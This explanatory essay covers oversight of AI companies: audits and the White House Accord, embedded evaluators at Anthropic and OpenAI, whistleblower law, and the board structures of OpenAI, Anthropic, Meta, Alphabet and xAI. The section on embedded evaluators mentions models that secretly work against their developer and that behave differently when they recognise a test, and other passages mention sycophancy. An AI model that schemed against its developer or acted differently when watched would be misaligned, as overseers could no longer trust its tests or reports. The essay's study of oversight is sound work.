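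Only records and witnesses can settle whether the change was deliberate. Records from before the release are the most useful, because staff wrote them without knowing that anyone would complain. If staff forecast extra bookings for the hotel chain in a change request, or the company is paid for each booking under a contract, the result is hard to call an accident. Test results show what the approvers had seen when they signed.

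Outside tests can help investigators find these documents. Hourly monitoring can narrow the time of a change to about a day, so a regulator can ask for everything the company released that day instead of a year of emails. Investigators need witnesses when people made the decision in a meeting or phone call and wrote nothing down. Witnesses can also contradict the official version, as OpenAI's employees did when they told the Times about the objections to HH. xAI never named the people behind Grok's unauthorised changes, so the public has only the company's explanation of why they acted.

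Customers who find a change can add to the record themselves by sending the vendor their prompts, dates and results in writing and asking who approved the change. The vendor may refuse to explain, as Lambda and Nebius did, but it can no longer say it was unaware.

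## Checking the controls: internal audit and outside auditors

A vendor can refuse to tell a customer who approved a change, but it will find it harder to refuse an auditor who has a right to read the approvals. For this reason, banks and listed companies have several groups that check one another's work. AI companies have begun to copy this arrangement, and in September 2026 six of them promised the White House that they would adopt it.

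### The layered model

In a bank, the staff who lend and trade are first responsible for controlling the risks they take. A separate risk department sets limits and monitors whether staff stay within them. Internal auditors then check whether these controls work, and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, calls this arrangement the Three Lines Model. Auditors from an outside firm provide a further check.

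Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed the same structure for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that internal auditors could find controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that internal auditors slow the company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they recognise bad practices.

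Banks had these layers before the 2008 financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the layers had given them a misplaced sense of security. For example, suppose three layers each miss a bad change 20% of the time (an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, since $0.2^3 = 0.008$. But if all three rely on the same change log, they will all miss any change that somebody keeps out of it.

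A company can also have a safety committee that resembles internal audit but does a different job. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group's advice is useful before a launch, but people who recommended a safeguard are poorly placed to judge afterwards whether it worked, so a director should ask who else checks it.

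### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the short text, in which the companies agree to four layers of controls and audits. The right-hand column of the table applies each layer to the earlier example of a chatbot that management has secretly told to favour one hotel chain.

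| Layer | What the companies promised | Likely result for the hotel instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking | No alarm, since recommending a hotel is none of these |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls and monitoring operate as intended and that staff fix any problems | The team confirms that the controls work |
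| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess the same controls and monitoring | The auditor agrees |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that staff fix any problems | The directors receive clean reports |

The companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". Like OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, this promise doesn't cover the hotel instruction, because management intended it. A strict auditor might argue that secretly selling recommendations breaks another line in the Accord, about developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", but none of the four layers requires anyone to check for this.

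The Accord has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test, what to report and whether to publish it. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that this lets them "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

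The original text had no deadlines either. The White House announced some after a December 3 meeting with the signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The announcement describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety, so it doesn't extend the audits to undisclosed changes.

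Most of the public progress so far is at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both promised before the Accord to admit outside evaluators. For Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which took part on behalf of xAI), the clearest commitment is the dates agreed in December. To find out in January whether they kept it, anyone can ask each company for the auditor's name, the contract's scope and who signed it.

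### What an auditor would have to examine

To catch the hotel instruction, an auditor has to compare four sets of records: deployment logs, approvals, the specification's history and the reward data.

The deployment logs are the best place to start, because they record which model, prompt and settings produced the answers that users received. The auditor traces a sample of these answers back to approved versions. If there is no approval, somebody made an unauthorised change. The auditor then checks each approval against what the company told its users, to find changes that management approved but did not disclose.

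The record of each approval should include the reason for the change and any forecast of extra income. The specification's history shows whether the company weakened a rule shortly before the rule would have got in its way, for example by deleting "do not favour partners" a month before signing a contract with a hotel chain. The reward data shows whether training pushed the model to favour the chain without any instruction in the prompt. The auditor needs all of these records because a company could put the preference in whichever place the auditor doesn't look.

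The auditor should choose the sample, and it may have to be large. Suppose a company makes 260 changes a year and hides three of them. If the auditor checks 25 at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is

$$1 - \frac{235 \times 234 \times 233}{260 \times 259 \times 258} \approx 26\%$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 164 of the 260. It is more efficient to check every change that mentions a sponsor, a competitor, the company's owner or a revenue target, and to sample the rest. It also helps to compare the number of prompt versions with the number of approvals. If the servers ran 263 versions that year and the company can produce only 260 approvals, it needs to explain the other three.

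Financial auditors have an advantage over AI auditors because they start with accounts that management has prepared and signed, and test whether those accounts are right. A named executive at an AI company could similarly sign a statement that the company has listed every objective it trained or instructed the system to pursue, and has told users about any that conflict with their interests. This would give the auditor a definite claim to test, and would identify who had vouched for it if it turned out to be false.

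### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27m for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set many of the rules in the middle column below.

| Question | Auditor of a company listed in the United States | Auditor or evaluator under the Accord |
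|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The company, which may leave the choice to managers |
| What else can the auditor sell to the client? | No bookkeeping, financial systems design or internal audit work, among other services | No limit |
| Can the auditor's staff take jobs with the client? | Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job, or their firm loses the audit | No limit |
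| Who checks the auditor? | A public oversight board inspects audit firms | No one in particular |
| Who sees the result? | Investors, in the annual report | Whoever the company chooses, beyond the board committee |

Even under the rules in the middle column, the client pays the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests how much this can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) had auditors randomly assigned to about half of 473 factories, paid them fixed fees from a central fund, and had some measurements repeated to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the result doesn't isolate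 the effect of payment. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging an AI system's objective, and an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily when the evidence is ambiguous.

A central fund could work for AI too. The six signatories could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and someone other than the companies could assign the auditors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for such work. The money may well produce more trained evaluators, who are scarce. But Accenture's main business includes helping companies adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology.

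Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists what the Accord should have defined: minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. She also describes how a weak audit can look strong when a company hires a firm that helped design its controls, agrees on a narrow scope and then shows customers a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so strict accreditation rules would probably bring it business. Her list is still sensible, and most of it matches what financial auditors already accept.

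Trump administration officials doubted the independence of the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An evaluator can answer these objections, like the one about money, by publishing its methods and letting a rival repeat the work.

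### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release comes too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which no test of the model can reveal, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The point about procedures is especially relevant to undisclosed changes, because the evidence of who approved them is in the company's files.

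In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, had started work with that access. OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

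| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with office space, company laptops and roughly the systems access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | A narrow review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
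| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | After any redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
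| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for detecting a hidden change. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly dispute the removal without disclosing the information, so readers would know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters.

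Anthropic did not offer all of this at the start. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of the model's architecture remain off limits. Architecture matters little for this purpose. The other two exclusions are more serious, because a hidden preference would show up in customers' conversations, and a company could hide an awkward decision by having a lawyer write the memo. An evaluator can get round the exclusion of customer data by asking for anonymised answers, and should ask for a list of the privileged documents withheld.

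Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or end their contract. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He expects them to find real problems where they look, but thinks those findings will be weak evidence about the rest of the company.

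OpenAI's programme is further from what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property.

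OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The four assignments are pilots, but even four months is much better than the six days that three outside researchers got on OpenAI's premises for an earlier investigation, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Those researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

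In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work. A possible takeover is the kind of conflict that Desai wants evaluators to disclose. OpenAI's protocols do include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods".

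For undisclosed changes, what outside evaluators are assigned to examine matters more than how much access they have. Apollo will look for models that work against OpenAI's intentions, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run. Neither assignment would cover a reward that OpenAI had deliberately added to favour a hotel chain, even if an evaluator happened to see it. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes a little closer to covering such a change, because OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its decisions to release models. In the next contracts, OpenAI would only need to ask evaluators to check also whether it told users about every change that affected whose interests the system serves.

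### Audit laws

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its programme as supporting its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI can end the programme without breaking any law, so some legislators want to make outside audits compulsory or regulate the people who perform them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Two California bills focus on the auditors. One of them, AB 1405, as introduced by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Customers could then check whether anyone had complained about an auditor, though enrolment wouldn't prove that the auditor was competent.

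Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. A certified developer would get a defence in some lawsuits over harm its system caused. Companies would have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A certified developer would also expect to pay less for any harm, so it would have less incentive to stop a harmful system. The protection would be easier to justify if developers lost it for hiding something from the certifier.

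Europe already has an audit law that covers the objectives of recommendation systems on large platforms. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the platform has disclosed the main criteria behind its recommendations, as Article 27 requires. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must publish the report, though it can remove confidential parts. Legislators who wanted to cover hotel recommendations by chatbots could copy most of these rules.

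Lawsuits are a slower way to obtain the records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the same week the company announced its evaluators. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations are unproven, but a plaintiff can use the court to demand emails and approvals that no evaluator's contract covers.

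### How bad news reaches an auditor

An auditor who doesn't know about the hotel contract won't ask for it. The person who knows is usually an employee, and whether they speak up depends on how safe it is to do so.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo make this difficult. If an employee approaches the evaluators without OpenAI's advance approval, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who wants to report an executive's secret instruction is unlikely to do so if the company will find out first. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy on Slack before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

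Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a reasonable basis, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But Apollo won the right to explain such limits publicly and to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers of its reports should note how often OpenAI declines and on which subjects.

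OpenAI has also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The public can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, but they give OpenAI employees a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward. Korbak later wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise.

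In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their freedom to criticise the company and the equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين* reports that Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. It also reports that the company promised not to cancel anyone's earned equity and released former staff from their promise not to criticise it unless that promise was mutual. That August, Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses so that employees could raise concerns and "feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In October 2024 the company published a policy on raising concerns. A director at any AI company can check for similar clauses in the current exit agreement,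 and should also read the equity plan, which may contain a threat to take back shares.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. A frontier developer can't punish these employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep it from that person.

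But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the act, catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn in damage. An advertising engineer who reports the hotel instruction is not covered, because the engineer does not have that responsibility and the instruction does not pose that kind of risk. California's general whistleblower law may help, because it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, and secretly selling recommendations may be illegal deception. But the engineer would have to be fairly confident in that legal argument before risking a job on it.

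Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more cases by protecting employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or violations of federal law in the development or use of AI. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The European Union's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of consumer law and has applied to the AI Act since August 2026, so the engineer might be better protected when reporting the instruction in Dublin than in San Francisco.

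These laws mostly protect reports made to the authorities or within the company. They may not cover reports to an outside auditor, so the audit contract has to protect those. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and a board committee could go further by giving every employee and contractor a way to contact the auditor directly. The contract should forbid the company from asking who has done so, and should require the auditor to send any report about senior management straight to the committee.

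## Giving a board the power to stop management

A board committee must be able to act when an auditor reports an executive's secret instruction. Directors can overrule management only if they find out in time, have the legal authority to intervene, have duties that allow them to give up profit, and can withstand opposition from executives, staff and investors. The committees that six companies promised in the White House Accord will need to meet all four conditions. OpenAI's board failed to meet two of them in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and rehired him four days later.

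### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The job of OpenAI's nonprofit board was to put the public mission ahead of investors' profits. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said he had made that job very difficult for years by withholding information and sometimes lying. She gave examples in a 2024 interview, reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, so they couldn't tell whether the procedures worked.

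Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supported parts of this account under oath in 2026. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what the chief executive said, according to Piedmont Exedra. In testimony reported in Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

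These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

Toner called the chief executive, Altman, the board's "main conduit to the company". The directors got better information only when people went around him. In October 2023 two executives told the directors about their experiences with Altman and sent them screenshots and documents. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence.

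The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Their duties also allowed the dismissal, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors owe their loyalty to its mission.

But the directors could not withstand the reaction. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the board had acted quickly, without warning key people or giving Altman a chance to answer, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. Murati, who had herself complained about Altman, wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. More than 95% of employees asked for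 his return and the board's resignation, according to Bret Taylor, who became chairman.

Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors, who started pulling out when the board dismissed Altman. The sale went ahead in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80bn, up from $29bn a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1m at the old price were worth about $2.8m at the new one, and they might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed. After the dismissal, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, offered jobs to the entire staff. Toner adds that employees heard they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some feared he would retaliate against them.

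The directors consulted almost nobody, which left them without allies, but if they had consulted widely, Altman would probably have found out and organised against them. A board can prepare for this problem before it needs to dismiss anyone by choosing an interim chief executive, arranging for sales of employees' shares to continue through a change of leadership, and negotiating a computing contract that the supplier can't cancel because of such a change.

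WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI has published only the summary, so outsiders can't check that finding against the evidence. If the finding is right, the crisis is better evidence about removing a chief executive than about stopping a product, which a board might do with less resistance.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

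OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pushed back, and OpenAI changed the plan. On October 28, 2025, it completed a reorganisation of its ownership and control, which it calls a recapitalisation. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the revised plan in court.

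The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns around a quarter of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the Foundation's special Class N shares give it sole power to appoint the business's directors. The business can't change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's written approval. It also can't create new shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for existing types of stock, so people who bought shares in a future OpenAI listing might not get a vote on its directors.

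Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the business also gives the committee an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security.

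The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business but can attend all its board meetings. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the recapitalisation took effect. He receives the information the business's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety. This access would not have solved the problem Toner described, because a chief executive who misled those directors would also mislead him.

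Another clause in the memorandum could help more. The business must give the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The clause seems designed mainly to support the Foundation's own work, but the Foundation could argue that checking the business is part of its mission, and use the clause to borrow engineers who can read the change log and reward data directly.

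According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. This is an unusually strong duty, but neither state's document defines a safety issue. A model that encourages delusions would probably count as one, but a secret instruction to favour one hotel chain probably wouldn't, so the directors could weigh the income from it against the harm to travellers.

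The structure's main weakness is that the same people can serve on both boards. The terms required only two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the business's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Directors who serve on both boards help supervise decisions they helped make. They must take annual training on their duties, but the business's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. Both documents use the word "sole" for the Foundation's power to appoint directors but not for its power to remove them, so a regulator should ask who else can remove them.

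The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, still saw the mission-only duty and the committee's powers as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

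The two states provide some outside enforcement. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business or a reduction in its own rights. Senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court. These terms would not alert the attorneys general to a changed reward signal, but Bonta's office could ask about such changes at its quarterly meetings.

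### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38m in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130bn to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims.

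The jury never considered whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out, so the verdict is not evidence of whether the present structure works. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

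Expert witnesses had disagreed about the merits of Musk's lawsuit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the nonprofit had given up value to other stakeholders without properly assessing what it got in return. Two other law professors saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Schizer's most useful testimony for a director addressed a claim by Musk's lawyers that Altman had released a model without a required safety review. Schizer said a board could not accept such a release, even if the model turned out to be safe. The same standard would suit a change of objective that skipped approval but did no harm.

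### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a trust elects most of its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds all of the company's Class T shares. Under the May 2024 charter, those shares elect three of five directors once the company has raised enough money or enough time has passed. Investors with preferred stock elect one of the other two directors, and holders of common stock, mostly founders and employees, elect the other. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's appointees now hold a majority of the board seats.

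Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors, so to stop a harmful product they would usually have to persuade the board or replace enough directors. This is a reasonable check on a company's general direction, but slow in an emergency.

According to Anthropic's 2023 description, most amendments to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without it. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't work out which combination of investors and founders would be enough. A large customer that relies on the trust as a safeguard should ask what majorities are required and how the voting shares are divided.

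It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Anthropic's legal advisers, who say the company itself and large enough groups of long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. Shareholders have hardly any reason to sue trustees for letting the company make money unsafely, although they do have a reason to sue trustees who cost it money.

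Anthropic's planned share listing would require it to describe its voting arrangements to investors, and might require it to publish the trust agreement. Under Delaware law, listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue directors for neglecting the company's public benefit. Plaintiffs in a private company must together own at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company they need only 2% or $2m worth, whichever is less. At an illustrative valuation of $500bn, listing would lower Anthropic's threshold from $10bn to $2m.

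Listing would also let employees and investors see within a day how much a board decision, such as withdrawing a model, had cost them. But employees who had been able to sell shares gradually would have less money at stake in any single week than OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. A hostile bidder would struggle to take over the board while the trust elected most of it, but one who bought enough votes might try to amend the trust.

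### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and xAI

At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, while other voting shares carry one. If one person owns a fraction $f$ of the voting shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else has ordinary ones, that person controls the company when

$$10f > 1 - f, \quad \text{so} \quad f > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

or about 9.1%. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes.

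| Company | Who elects most directors | How directors must treat profit | Who could replace directors who stopped a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Ignore it on safety and security; otherwise balance it against the mission | The Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Balance it against the public benefit | The trust, or shareholders if they first changed the trust |
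| Meta | Zuckerberg | Pursue it, with wide discretion | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pursue it, with wide discretion | Page and Brin |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk | Pursue it, with wide discretion | Musk |

A controlling founder can choose to give up profit because no other shareholder can remove him. He is therefore better placed than almost any board to withdraw a harmful product. But if he wants to keep it, directors who oppose him can expect to lose their seats. They can still resign publicly, refuse to sign documents or alert a regulator.

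xAI shows how easily a company can give up a public commitment. It started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, with the mission of understanding the universe. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, still described it that way in July 2025. A month later CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. If a Cambridge management professor who studies these companies could miss the change, most customers would have too. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so any xAI decision that reaches the board now competes for its attention with rockets and satellites.

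### Whether profit wears these structures down

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments over time. In an invented example, a shareholder owns 1,000 shares in a company with safeguards, and a bidder who would drop them offers $5 a share above the market price, so she would gain $5,000 by selling. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $100,000 to prevent the harm from dropping the safeguards. But her shares have one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome. If she feels responsible for the harm only in proportion to that chance, it counts for $10 and she sells. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though they would have preferred to keep the safeguards. Managers who want to avoid a takeover may therefore drop the safeguards themselves.

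The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave valuable stakes in future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want the share price to rise, and can cripple the company by leaving or withholding computing power. On this view, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft won in 2023 because the company couldn't operate without them, regardless of its charter.

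The argument fits the timing of the employees' share sale, but the chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation. Employees may also have feared retaliation, liked their colleagues or found the board's explanation inadequate. The evidence from later events is mixed too. OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's oversight, as the argument would predict, but two attorneys general with no stake in its profits stopped it. OpenAI also gave up some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, although it soon had a replacement.

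Drift is not inevitable, either. Foundations control many companies in northern Europe, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and research cited in the chapter finds that such companies are relatively successful commercially. They seem to hold on to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and see themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's boards overlap, so they lack much of that separation, and Anthropic's one-year terms give trustees little time to come to feel like owners. Both companies could fix these problems without giving up any profit. They could also pay only cash to the people who can halt a release, so that those people would lose no money if the share price fell.

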